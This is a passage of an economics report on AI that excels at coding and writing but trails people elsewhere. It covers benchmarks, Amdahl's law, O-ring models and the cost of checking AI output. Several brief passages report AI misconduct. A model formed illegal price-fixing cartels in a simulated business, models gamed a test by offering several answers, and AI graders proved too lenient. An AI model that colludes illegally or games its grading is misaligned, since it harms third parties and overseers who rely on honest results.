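# AI that excels at coding and writing but is less capable than people overall: what gaps it would leave in the economy

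## What it means to be better at coding and writing but less capable overall

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text and produce prose, answers and computer code on request. Their abilities are uneven. The same model can write a working program in seconds and then get a question wrong that most people find trivial. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, describes a software engineer in Sri Lanka who had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked several leading chatbots whether to walk or drive. They advised him to walk. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "jagged intelligence" for this pattern, and economists have since adopted it.

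AI could become far better than people at coding and writing while staying worse at other things that production needs. Code and documents would then cost very little. But a company that sells accounting software also has to find out what its customers do all day, decide whether a new version is safe to release, and calm a client whose payroll failed. If AI does this work badly and the people who do it well can't keep pace, the code has to wait for them. Economists already use similar premises. Ide and Talamàs (2026) study AI that beats humans in some dimensions of intelligence and trails them in others. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) describes a small hypothetical economy in which coding and writing are the two productive skills.

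### Tasks, jobs and workflows

A task is a piece of work with its own result, such as fixing a bug or drafting a letter. A job is the set of tasks that one person does for a wage. A workflow is a sequence of tasks, usually spread over several jobs, that produces something customers will pay for. Most AI tests measure performance on tasks, but employers pay for jobs and customers pay for the results of workflows, so a superhuman score on a task is weaker evidence of economic value than it seems. Second Thoughts' *I'm a Senior Software Engineer* suggests that many people overestimate how much time software engineers spend writing code. An AI that codes better than any engineer may therefore still be unable to do an engineer's job.

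A tool substitutes for a kind of labour if improving the tool or lowering its price makes that labour less worth paying for, and complements it if the labour becomes more worth paying for. Metz gives the example of the pocket calculator, which substituted for adding up columns by hand and complemented the rest of an accountant's work. Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties both gain when each does the work for which it gives up the least other work, even if one of them is better at everything. A person can therefore still earn money alongside an AI that is better at every task, provided that running the AI costs something and the wage she can get is still worth working for.

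### Two senses of "specialised"

A capability profile lists how well a person or system does at each kind of task, instead of giving one overall score. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a way to make one. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with the breadth of human ability.) They would divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, give the same tests to the AI and a large sample of adults, and record the percentage of people the AI outperforms on each faculty. They think a system below the human median on even one faculty is likely to struggle in at least some real-world settings.

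People use "specialised" for two kinds of AI system with uneven abilities. One is a narrow system built for a single purpose, such as AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) cites a taxonomy that ranks AlphaGo as "Virtuoso Narrow AI". The other kind is a broad model that will attempt almost anything and does some of it badly. AlphaGo's limits cause no confusion because people only use it for Go. But a broad model gives a fluent answer to nearly every request, so its users have to find out for themselves where the answers are poor.

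This scenario is mainly about models with broad but uneven abilities, and part of the unevenness comes from how companies train them. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on many problems and learns which methods succeed, works well where success is easy to define, as it is for code, which either passes a test or fails it. The economist Joshua Gans told Metz that this makes coding "not representative of everything AI does". Models' strength in writing comes instead from the enormous supply of text to learn from, and feedback on writing is much less clear, especially for creative work. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* adds that early models improved in all areas as they learned from the internet, whereas later gains come from data and exercises that developers deliberately choose. If so, what a model does well or badly depends partly on where developers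 have put their effort.

An older explanation attributes the pattern to the tasks themselves. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that tasks people find hard may be easy for machines, and the reverse. Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests, while a one-year-old's perception and mobility remained out of reach. His explanation was that evolution has had far longer to perfect movement than abstract thought. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company with a commercial interest in the subject, recently made a similar point, saying that language models can solve olympiad mathematics problems but can't write down the answer with a pencil.

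Moravec's paradox is a weak guide to which gaps will last. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested it, and that it looks true because researchers ignore two large groups of tasks. Tasks that are easy for both people and machines bore them, and they make no progress on tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they are bound to fit the paradox. Computer vision was a standard example of a problem that was hard for machines until deep learning brought a breakthrough around 2012. Narayanan thinks the paradox gives similar false comfort about robotics.

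### Adding up a profile

Calling an AI "less capable overall" combines its abilities at different skills into one number, which depends on how far strengths may offset weaknesses. In an invented example, a piece of work has three steps of equal size, each needing a different skill, and the score for each skill is the number of such steps a worker could finish in an hour.

An AI at (12, 12, 1) needs five minutes for the first step, five for the second and an hour for the last. That is 70 minutes for three steps, or 2.57 steps an hour. A person at (4, 4, 4) needs 15 minutes for each, 45 in all, which makes 4 an hour. These rates are the harmonic means of the two profiles, the number of skills divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

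3 / (1/12 + 1/12 + 1/1) = 2.57

The AI is three times as good as the person at coding and writing but has a lower overall score. Making it infinitely fast at both would raise its score only to 3. Raising its weak third skill from 1 to 2 would raise the score to 4.5, above the person's.

The AI also does better with a partner. Imas and colleagues score a team by averaging its members' scores on each skill and then taking the harmonic mean of those averages. An equal mix of the AI and the person has skills of (8, 8, 2.5) and scores 4.6, better than either alone. Dividing the steps between them would do better still. If the AI did the first two steps and the person did the last, with nothing lost in between, the work would take 25 minutes instead of the person's 45. But if the person needed more than the 20 minutes saved to understand and repair the AI's work, she would finish sooner by doing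 all three steps herself.

The ranking reverses under an ordinary average, with the AI at 8.3 and the person still at 4. This matters because a prominent measure of general intelligence uses the ordinary average. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) weights ten cognitive domains equally and gives GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, a little under 60%, even though it scored zero for storing new long-term memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) recalculates the result with a harmonic mean and gets zero, which Fourati considers too severe. It is certainly too severe for economic purposes, since a firm can often get what its AI lacks from elsewhere. How easily it can do so varies by type of production, and economists measure it with the elasticity of substitution.

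### Less capable than whom?

The other half of the phrase, "than people", is just as vague. The average person is the most common standard, and a surprisingly easy one to meet. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. That suits a study of cognition, but the typical adult cannot program or replace a boiler, so doing either better than a typical adult is not enough to get hired. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports thresholds at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of *skilled* adults, which are closer to the standard an employer applies.

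A much stricter standard is to match the best person at each task, and no human meets it. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that people are not general intelligences either, and Hendrycks and colleagues exclude from their definition of AGI any "superhuman aggregate" of what all educated people know. But an employer who can hire a different expert for each task comes close to buying such an aggregate, so the comparison with an organisation matters most for production.

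Imas and colleagues show the difference with a coder who has a skill of 9 in coding and 1 in writing, and a writer with the reverse. Each scores 1.8 overall when working alone. Together they average 5 in both skills, for an overall score of 5. An AI at 3 in both skills would beat either of them working alone but lose to the pair. Extra copies of an AI would not balance its skills, because every copy has the same weaknesses. Ten copies of a system at (12, 12, 1) still average (12, 12, 1). A firm could add a different AI system that is strong where the first is weak, if one exists. So an AI can be less capable overall than the teams people work in, even if it is at least as capable as nearly every individual.

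### Shortfalls and holes

A shortfall is a task at which AI is worse than the people who do it now. AI can be uneven without having any shortfalls. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, the management scholar Ethan Mollick discusses a forecast by the writer Tomas Pueyo in which AI stays uneven but improves so fast that even its weakest skills surpass people's. Mollick doubts this, mainly because language models do not permanently learn from new tasks as people do, and that may be hard to fix. This report assumes, for the sake of argument, that Mollick is right.

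Most shortfalls do little damage. Mollick describes a study in which GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, took two days to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews (exhaustive summaries of medical evidence), work that would have taken people about twelve work-years. The system could not open supplementary files or write to researchers for unpublished data, but these failures accounted for less than 1% of the errors. A knowledgeable person can supply what is missing in a tiny fraction of the time saved, so the shortfall delays the work very little, even though Mollick is right that the case proves the work resists full automation.

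A shortfall in the AI's abilities is a hole if it holds up output. This happens when a workflow needs the task and either neither people nor other technology can do it at reasonable cost in the quantity the AI's output calls for, or their work cannot be joined to the AI's without losing most of the gain. Slowness alone does not make a task a hole. A clinical trial takes years because patients take years to recruit, treat and monitor, whoever designed the drug, and AI is no worse than people at speeding trials up.

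Plumbing is a plain shortfall for a system that only handles text. Anyone fitting out a building needs it, but they can hire a plumber at a known price, and the plumber's work combines easily with the AI's. The AI can draw up the quotation, order the parts and manage the schedule, and the plumber can quickly see whether the parts are right. Plumbing would become a hole only if cheap design and planning led to so much construction that there weren't enough plumbers.

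Checking AI-written code is a more worrying case. A throwaway script may need no check, but payroll software does. Automated tests catch some faults with little effort. Metz reported in April 2026 that coding systems were poor at working out how each piece fits into a larger application and needed people for that, and tests help less with this weakness. Skilled reviewers can check how the pieces fit, but they don't gain more hours when the AI produces ten times as much code.

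Joining the work is harder still, because the reviewer does not know where to look. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that systems which fail unpredictably "resist integration into human social networks", and Gans (2026) models this problem mathematically in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. He compares the AI's knowledge to a bridge with unevenly spaced pylons, where the risk is greatest in the middle of long spans. If spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average she experiences is 6.8 metres. A user who can tolerate gaps of up to 6 metres would be right to stay off the bridge, although its published average looks safe. If she could see the pylons, she would use the AI for the short spans and do the rest of the work another way. Gans's analysis is theoretical and includes no measurements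 of code review, but it explains how a reviewer can end up reading everything, which can easily use up the 20 minutes in the example above.

Winning a client's trust is the hardest of these cases to classify. A firm that advises on mergers needs that trust, though someone selling stock images can do without it. Mollick judges, without offering measurements, that people are still better at getting buy-in from the many parties to a decision and grasping the unwritten rules about what they need. People can do this work, but trust takes years to build and belongs to particular people, so a firm whose AI suddenly drafts ten times as many reports cannot get ten times as much trust by hiring. The joining test also brings in checking, since a partner who puts her name to a report has to know it well enough to answer for it. Some clients may also want a person to be responsible, in which case a better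 AI would not close the gap.

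## Where AI systems are strong and weak at the end of 2026

Most of what researchers know about what AI can and can't do comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with set scoring rules. Scores depend heavily on which tasks the testers chose and what they counted as success, so a single score can badly mislead readers about how much of a field's work AI can do. In November 2026 Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, had the best score on two tests of legal work reported by Mercor, a company that tests AI models and sells training data to their developers. It got 76.7% of the tasks right on one, according to *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, and 27.4% on the other, according to *APEX Benchmarks*.

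### Software and mathematics

AI is strongest where a computer can check the answer. OpenAI's flagship model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, according to the company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). The best score was about 5% when that tier appeared in July 2025, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The two scores are not quite comparable, because the research institute Epoch AI has since corrected the problems and cut their number from 50 to 43.

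AI performance on software tasks is more uneven than its reputation suggests. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, ranks in the top five on each of the following tests in Mercor's listing, but its scores range from 20% to 98%.

| Test | What the model had to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a reported fault in one of 12 popular Python projects | 98.2% |
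| DeepSWE | Make a large, new change to an existing project | 72.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Finish a long technical job through a command line | 58.3% |
| FrontierCode | Write a change good enough to merge into the project | 54.6% |
| ProgramBench | Rebuild a whole program from a working copy and its documentation | 20.0% |

The lower scores come from jobs that are bigger or whose standards are harder to check. SWE-bench Verified counts a fix if it passes the project's automated tests. FrontierCode also requires the fix to stick to its purpose and follow the project's conventions. Trouble meeting these extra requirements is similar to the weakness with larger applications that Metz reported.

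Low scores on ProgramBench are doubtful evidence that models are worse than people, because the models have six hours to rebuild programs as large as SQLite, a widely used database, and few if any programmers could do that. The 98% at the top of the table may overstate coding ability. Mercor wrote 50 new tasks in the style of SWE-bench Verified, and Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, scored 78.7% on them against 95.9% on the originals. The new tasks may be harder, or the model may have seen the originals, which are public, during training. Mercor sells newly written tasks, so it has an interest in the second explanation.

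### Documents with a clear brief

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's broad test of office work. It covers 44 mainly digital occupations, chosen for having the largest total pay in each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned work they had done into tasks, each with a request and usually some reference files. The average task takes an expert seven hours. Other experts from the same occupation compared the AI's document, spreadsheet or slide deck with a human expert's, without labels showing which was which. In October 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons.

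Some of the remaining faults were easy to fix. GPT-5 lost mainly because of bad formatting, and prompting it to check its own work raised its win rate by five percentage points.

Mercor now lists scores of up to 88.3% on the same tasks. According to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, an AI judge marks each answer and the score is the average mark, so it doesn't measure how often AI beats the experts. Models have improved a great deal since Claude Opus 4.1, so they probably now match the experts on this kind of task, but only a new round of comparisons with human work could confirm it.

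### From single answers to workflows

At the start of 2026, AI seemed to do much worse on workflows than on single tasks. Mercor (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 67% on professional tasks that call for a single answer. A month later, *APEX-Agents* (2026) introduced a test in which the AI does the work of an investment banking analyst, a management consultant or a corporate lawyer. It has to navigate a project's files and use several applications. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 24.0%.

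The fall from 67% to 24% exaggerates the difference, because the two numbers measure different things. The 67% is the average share of the grading criteria that an answer met, whereas the 24% is the share of tasks on which the AI met every criterion at its first attempt. Suppose a task has four criteria and a model has a 67% chance of meeting each, independently of the others. It will get the whole task right only 20% of the time:

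0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67 = 0.20

Real criteria are not independent, so the true figure would be higher, but the scoring could still cause much of the apparent collapse. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of 122 long professional workflows, Gemini 4 Carbon has a pass rate of 45.9% and a score of 77.4%, which presumably includes credit for partly finished work. For a firm, the score is the better guide only if someone can quickly find and finish the missing part.

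The gap between Mercor's two tests has since disappeared. By late November 2026 the best score was 84.2% on workflows and 81.1% on single answers. Part of the rise comes from changes to the workflow test. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ambiguous tasks were made clearer and that models were no longer rewarded for giving several answers to raise the chance that one was right. These changes raised scores overall. But on the revised test alone, the best score rose from 68.6% in early September to 84.2% about eleven weeks later, so most of the weakness people cited at the start of the year has gone.

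Reliability is still a problem. In September the most consistent model, GPT-6 Astra, solved only 56.3% of the tasks on all four attempts. Some models searched a project's messages for a missing instruction on one attempt but not on the next. A person can learn to search them consistently after one reprimand, but Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so only about 15% of the time, even though their instructions mentioned that the messages might contain useful information. Both models did much better when they searched.

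It is also hard to say which professions AI is best at. Law had the highest of Mercor's single-answer scores in December 2025, at 77.9%, and investment banking had the lowest, at 63.0%. On the workflow test in November 2026, law came last, at 76.7%, behind banking at 86.9% and consulting at 95.3%. Law covers so many different tasks that a model can score well or badly depending on which ones the testers pick.

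### Whole projects and whole businesses

AI does much worse on complete freelance projects. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 of them, covering 23 kinds of work such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the work a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators decided whether the AI's version was at least as good as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. At first the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. GPT-6 Astra and the Gemini 4 models came out after that result, so the share is probably higher now.

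The scores are low partly because so many of the projects involve drawings, 3D models, video or sound. In one, the client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a different stone. Fable 5's ring looked good at first sight, but the prongs were crude. In another, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a handsome picture of a redesigned bathroom, but supplied a malformed 3D model with it. The scores would probably have been lower if Mazeika and colleagues had included projects that need contact with other people, and higher if they had included back-end programming.

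The AI's work is not always cheap, either. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 for each project. If every attempt cost the full $150 and 15.8% succeeded, each acceptable result would cost about $950, compared with an average price of $633 for the professionals' work. The $950 is an upper limit on spending on the AI, since many attempts cost less than $150, but it leaves out the pay of the person who has to pick out the acceptable results.

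AI can't yet take over that checking. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models, but the judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. It ranked the AI models in nearly the right order but overrated the new ones. The Center thinks this happened because judging a 3D model properly requires opening it in the right software, which AI agents still do badly. Many of Mercor's scores also come from AI judges, so those scores warrant some caution. The judges' task is easier there, though, because they mostly check answers against a list written by an expert, and Bennett and colleagues found that their AI judge was more accurate than the average human grader.

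Running a business takes longer than any of these projects. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a test in which an AI manages a simulated vending-machine business for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and deals with late deliveries. Andon Labs, which created the test, has also put AI agents in charge of real shops. Distill Intelligence, a news aggregator, reports that an agent called Mona made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and lost money on one event to gain exposure. Without the shop's costs, we can't tell whether Mona is a competent manager. Distill also reports that Claude Fable 5 did poorly on Vending-Bench and formed price-fixing cartels in most runs. Price-fixing is illegal in most countries, so an owner could not leave such a manager unsupervised even if the shop made money.

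### Even progress or sudden jumps

How long these weaknesses will matter depends partly on whether AI improves evenly or in jumps. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in a skilled person's working time) that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave a horizon of one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring longer horizons. Success on these tasks, which are mainly in software and research, falls steeply as the tasks get longer, so a better model can nearly always succeed at tasks of a length at which an earlier model nearly always failed.

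*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) calls this pattern a crashing wave and contrasts it with a rising tide, in which AI gets somewhat better at everything at once. To find out which better describes ordinary work, the group at MIT took 6,648 tasks from O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and prepared one or two realistic examples of each. Five of 41 language models attempted each example. People with experience of the job gave more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 means a manager would accept the answer without edits and 9 means it is better than an average worker's. Across all the models, 60% of the answers got at least a 7 and 27% got a 9.

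They then estimated how the chance of success, p, depends on the time T that the task takes a person:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β log₁₀ T

β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Mertens and colleagues found a β of −0.27, so a model with a 60% chance of success on one task has a 53% chance on a task ten times as long. With METR's data they got −1.08, which would lower the 60% chance to 34%. The Center for AI Safety found no decline with length on the freelance projects. Models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly, but they finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

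Mertens and colleagues suspect that their curve is flatter than METR's because METR's tasks have more definite right answers. But even their computing and mathematical tasks have a β of only −0.29, so subject matter can't be the whole explanation. The curve may also be flatter because their prompts contain all the information a model needs. If a person spends eight hours of a ten-hour task finding things out, the model only has to do the other two hours' work.

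In their data, the success rate of the best models on tasks of an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025, and newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks. If this continues, AI will complete most of the tasks acceptably 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. They regard this as an upper bound, because developers may not be able to keep increasing computing power at the same rate.

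Mertens and colleagues also found that the length of task AI can do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. However, success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, so a small improvement in success corresponds to a huge increase in length, and they prefer to look at success rates. A firm that needed an acceptable answer four times out of five could have relied on these models only for tasks of about five minutes or less.

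The evidence that AI is improving evenly also covers only tasks that suit language models. Mertens and colleagues used GPT-4 to select tasks on which AI could save at least 10% of the time, and left out purely physical ones. This explains the odd result that, of 22 groups of occupations, AI did best in installation, maintenance and repair, with a success rate of 69.0%, and worst in law, with 49.8%. AI can write a repair technician's report, but the study didn't test whether it could repair the machine. The studies by Patwardhan and colleagues and by Mazeika and colleagues also left out physical work, so none of these scores measures how good robots are or how fast they are improving.

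AI progress seems to have been much more sudden on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the puzzles in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%, according to its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, according to the foundation's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A business started in the spring that relied on people being better at such puzzles would have lost much of that advantage in about six months.

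OpenAI reports a score of 99.9% for the same model, using different software around it and OpenAI's own methods of managing the information the model has in view. The extra 37 points therefore came from the software, so software changes may close some shortfalls without new training.

AI systems have improved much less at learning on the job, at least on the evidence up to 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues scored models on ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely tested model of human intelligence. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, the same as GPT-4, which dates from 2023. Fourati breaks this score down into learning associations, learning meaningful material and learning things word for word, and both models got zero on all three. In retrieving what they already knew, both scored 67% for fluency and zero for not making things up. These results don't cover any models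 from 2026. They also describe models on their own, and an AI agent that can save notes and read them later has a partial substitute for memory. But a firm would still have to make sure that the agent writes down the right things and looks them up, and several of the models that Bennett and colleagues tested often failed to look.

AI has improved fairly evenly at written tasks that come with all the information needed, but it has jumped ahead on some other tasks and barely improved on others. A firm therefore can't expect either pattern to hold for all its work. AI is also "still fairly poor at coordinating", according to Imas and colleagues.

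### What the tests leave out

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents for Epoch AI. They expect AI that scores better on these tests to be more useful in practice. But they do not think high scores would mean AI could take over a whole digital profession, because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained.

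Self-contained tasks leave out tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have but haven't written down. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that depend heavily on it, and found that models did worse with less context. Bennett and colleagues came a little closer to real work by scattering instructions through emails and spreadsheets, but the files still contained all the missing information. In a real company, some of it may be known only to a colleague who is unavailable.

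AI systems are also limited by what they can access. However well an AI writes, it can't help a bank customer with an account the bank can't let it see. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that need personal data or a company's own software, and Mertens and colleagues point out that giving a model the information it needs may be difficult, expensive or subject to regulation. In a test of customer service at a bank, Mercor gave the models about 700 policy documents, and the best model resolved 59.8% of the cases. An AI model simulated the customers, who were probably easier to deal with than people who had just lost money.

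Tests can measure whether work is good enough for someone to take responsibility for it, but not who will take that responsibility. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48.3% on a set of engineering tasks that required work a licensed reviewer would sign off on. Even if it scored 100%, a building project would still need the licensed reviewer, at least until the law changed.

Trust is the hardest thing to test, because careful testers try to keep it from affecting their results. The graders in GDPval did not know which work came from a person, which made their judgements of quality fairer. But a client choosing an adviser knows whether the adviser is a person, so a blind comparison can't measure the trust that work such as merger advice depends on.

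## What one weak step does to a chain of work

An AI that writes better code doesn't shorten the time it takes to win a client's trust, find out what an absent colleague knows or get a licensed reviewer's signature. How much a project gains from AI therefore depends on how much of the work was coding and writing.

### How much time AI can save

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors to a computer would do little for programs that could use them only part of the time. His argument became Amdahl's law, which applies to any job in which only some of the work gets faster. If coding and writing take up a share p of the hours and AI makes them s times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

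1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In an invented example, a software project takes 100 hours. Coding and writing take 40 of them, and talking to customers, agreeing on a design, testing, and training the client's staff take the other 60.

| | Coding and writing | Everything else | Total hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 40 | 60 | 100 | 1 |
| AI makes coding and writing ten times as fast | 4 | 60 | 64 | 1.56 |
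| AI makes them instant | 0 | 60 | 60 | 1.67 |
| Ten times as fast, with ten more hours of review | 4 | 70 | 74 | 1.35 |

Suppose a project takes 40 hours of coding and writing and 60 hours of other work. If AI makes the coding and writing ten times as fast, it saves 36 hours. Making them instant would save only four more, while cutting the other work by a tenth would save six. Ten hours of extra review would cancel more than a quarter of the 36 hours saved.

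The share of work that AI could speed up varies a lot between jobs. The economist Luis Garicano told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in an interview that a radiologist spends only 30% of his time looking at scans. An AI that read scans instantly and perfectly would make him at most 1.43 times as fast.

To turn the saved hours into extra projects, a firm also needs its coders to be able to do the other work. Suppose four of a firm's ten employees code, six do everything else, and neither group can do the other's work. Faster coding then leaves the coders idle for most of the day, and the firm finishes no more projects than before.

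### When one failure spoils the result

Amdahl's law deals only with time and takes it for granted that every step succeeds. The economist Michael Kremer modelled failure in 1993 with his O-ring theory, which he named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In its simplest form, a product is worth V if every step succeeds and nothing if any step fails. If the steps succeed independently at rates q₁ to qₙ, the product's expected value is

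V × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Ten steps that each succeed 99% of the time give a good product 90% of the time. If one of them succeeds only half the time, the chain succeeds only 46% of the time. Perfecting the other nine steps would raise that to 50%, while improving the weak step from 50% to 60% would raise it to 55%. Improving a step is also worth more when the other steps go well, so better AI coding makes it more urgent to fix whatever the AI does badly.

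In much real work, a weak step does less damage. Payroll software that gets tax wrong may be worthless to a client, but it's still useful if only the help page is clumsy. People can also repeat many steps. A step that works half the time takes two attempts on average, so the work takes longer but is no worse, as long as somebody notices the failures.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds a worker with a fixed amount of time to divide among her tasks. When a machine takes over one task, she can spend longer on the others and do them better. Suppose she has six hours for three tasks, and each hour she spends on a task, up to three, adds a third to its chance of success. At two hours each, every task succeeds two thirds of the time and the product works 30% of the time. A machine that succeeds at one task 60% of the time is worse at it than she is. But if she lets it do that task,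 she can spend three hours on each of the others and get both right, so the product works 60% of the time.

So a firm may benefit from giving AI a task that it does worse than people. Adding a second machine of the same quality would be a mistake, though, because it would lower the 60% to 36% and free up time that she has no use for. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that automating one task changes the return to automating the others, and that firms may need to automate several tasks together or none at all, even if the machines improve smoothly. They therefore expect people to lose less work than suggested by the widely used indices that count how many of a job's tasks AI could do.

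### Not knowing where the errors are

The worker in that example knows which task the machine does badly. Users of a jagged AI often don't, and Gans calculates what this costs them. In his model, tasks lie along a line and the AI knows the right answers at scattered points, like the pylons of his bridge. Between two known points, a and b, it has to guess. Its expected squared error at a task x is

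(x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

This is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. Its average over a gap of length X is X/6. If the known points lie at random with an average density of λ, the average gap is 1/λ long. But a task is more likely to fall in a long gap, as on the bridge, so the gap around a typical task is 2/λ long and the average error is 1/(3λ). Spacing the same number of points evenly would halve the error to 1/(6λ), so half of the error in this model comes from how unevenly the AI's knowledge is spread.

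Gans sets the value of a perfect answer at 1 and the value of doing without AI at 0. An answer is worth 1 − error/q, where q is the largest error at which it is still worth having. If the known points are just dense enough for the average error to equal q, a user who can't see where the errors are gains nothing from the AI. If she could see the expected error for each task and skip those where it is too high, she would gain 0.34 per task by Gans's formula. If the number of known points then doubles, she gains 0.50 without seeing the expected errors and 0.55 with them, so the value of seeing them falls from 0.34 to 0.05.

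Better AI may not solve the problem, because q is smaller where mistakes do more damage or are harder to catch. A model that is easily good enough for a throwaway script may be barely good enough for payroll. Adding known points at random also leaves the gaps as uneven relative to one another as before, so users will keep encountering surprising failures. They can learn from experience where a model fails, but Gans shows that this is slow when tasks differ in many ways, and the next model may fail in different places.

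In the model, a user either accepts the AI's answer or does without it. A programmer can also check it, which costs time.

### What checking costs

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat checking as a separate step and compare the cost of getting AI to do a task with the cost of having people check the result. Computing power keeps lowering the first cost, but checking takes human time and experience. They think chat, images and short pieces of code caught on first because people could check them in seconds. As AI takes on longer tasks, people will be able to check a smaller share of what it produces. Firms will then be tempted to use the rest unchecked, because they keep the savings while other people bear some of the damage.

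Checking depends less on human time than Catalini and colleagues suggest. Automated tests run thousands of checks on a program in minutes, and proof-checking software can verify mathematics that would take a person days to follow. But these tools only compare the work with a description of what it should do. Someone still has to find out whether the description matches what the customer needs, and this may be the part that AI does worst.

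A firm could also have another AI check the work, but Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence because the two systems may have the same blind spots. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 changes to a program and 100 of them contain a serious fault. A reviewer with different blind spots might catch 80 of the faulty changes, while one that shares the first AI's misunderstandings might catch only 20. The firm sees only the rejections, so the code looks better when the reviewer is worse. This worry is realistic, since the Center for AI Safety's AI judge was far too lenient with GPT-5.5's freelance projects.

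### When a job can be split

The 100-hour example assumes that AI can take over the coding and writing without changing the rest of the work. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) examines when this is possible, using a model of a job with two tasks. AI can either help a person with one task or do it alone while the person does the other. The job is a weak bundle if separating the tasks is cheap. AI then takes over its task, and the person's job becomes narrower. In a strong bundle, separating the tasks is expensive, so the person keeps both and does them better with AI's help.

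Briefly's *AI threatens jobs that can be 'unbundled'*, a news summary of their work, lists some reasons a job may be hard to split. One person may have to accept liability for all of it, doing one task may make that person better at another, or all the tasks may need the same background knowledge. A senior engineer's job can meet all these conditions. She is responsible for the program, writing parts of it teaches her how the rest works, and she needs to know the client's business both to design it and to test it. If AI writes the code, she has to read it to learn some of what she would have learned by writing it. The ten extra hours of review in the table may be partly a result of splitting her job.

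The strength of a bundle also depends on the technology. Gans argues in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* that automation splits a job if the machine has standardised interfaces, but can widen the job if running the machine requires the worker's own knowledge of the context. An AI that takes a fault report in a fixed format and returns a tested repair can work separately from the engineer. But if someone must explain the client's history to it each time, the person who knows the client should run it, and she may end up doing the coder's work as well as her own.

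### What happened in software

Software offers unusually good evidence on this because programmers record each stage of their work. They save related changes together as a *commit*, submit a batch of changes for colleagues to review as a *pull request*, and package a version for users as a *release*. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers by combining public records from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, with data on AI use from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells an AI coding tool. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with one who had been about as active in the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI, and compared how the two developers' output changed.

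The table gives the combined effect of tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone.

| Output | Compared with no AI |
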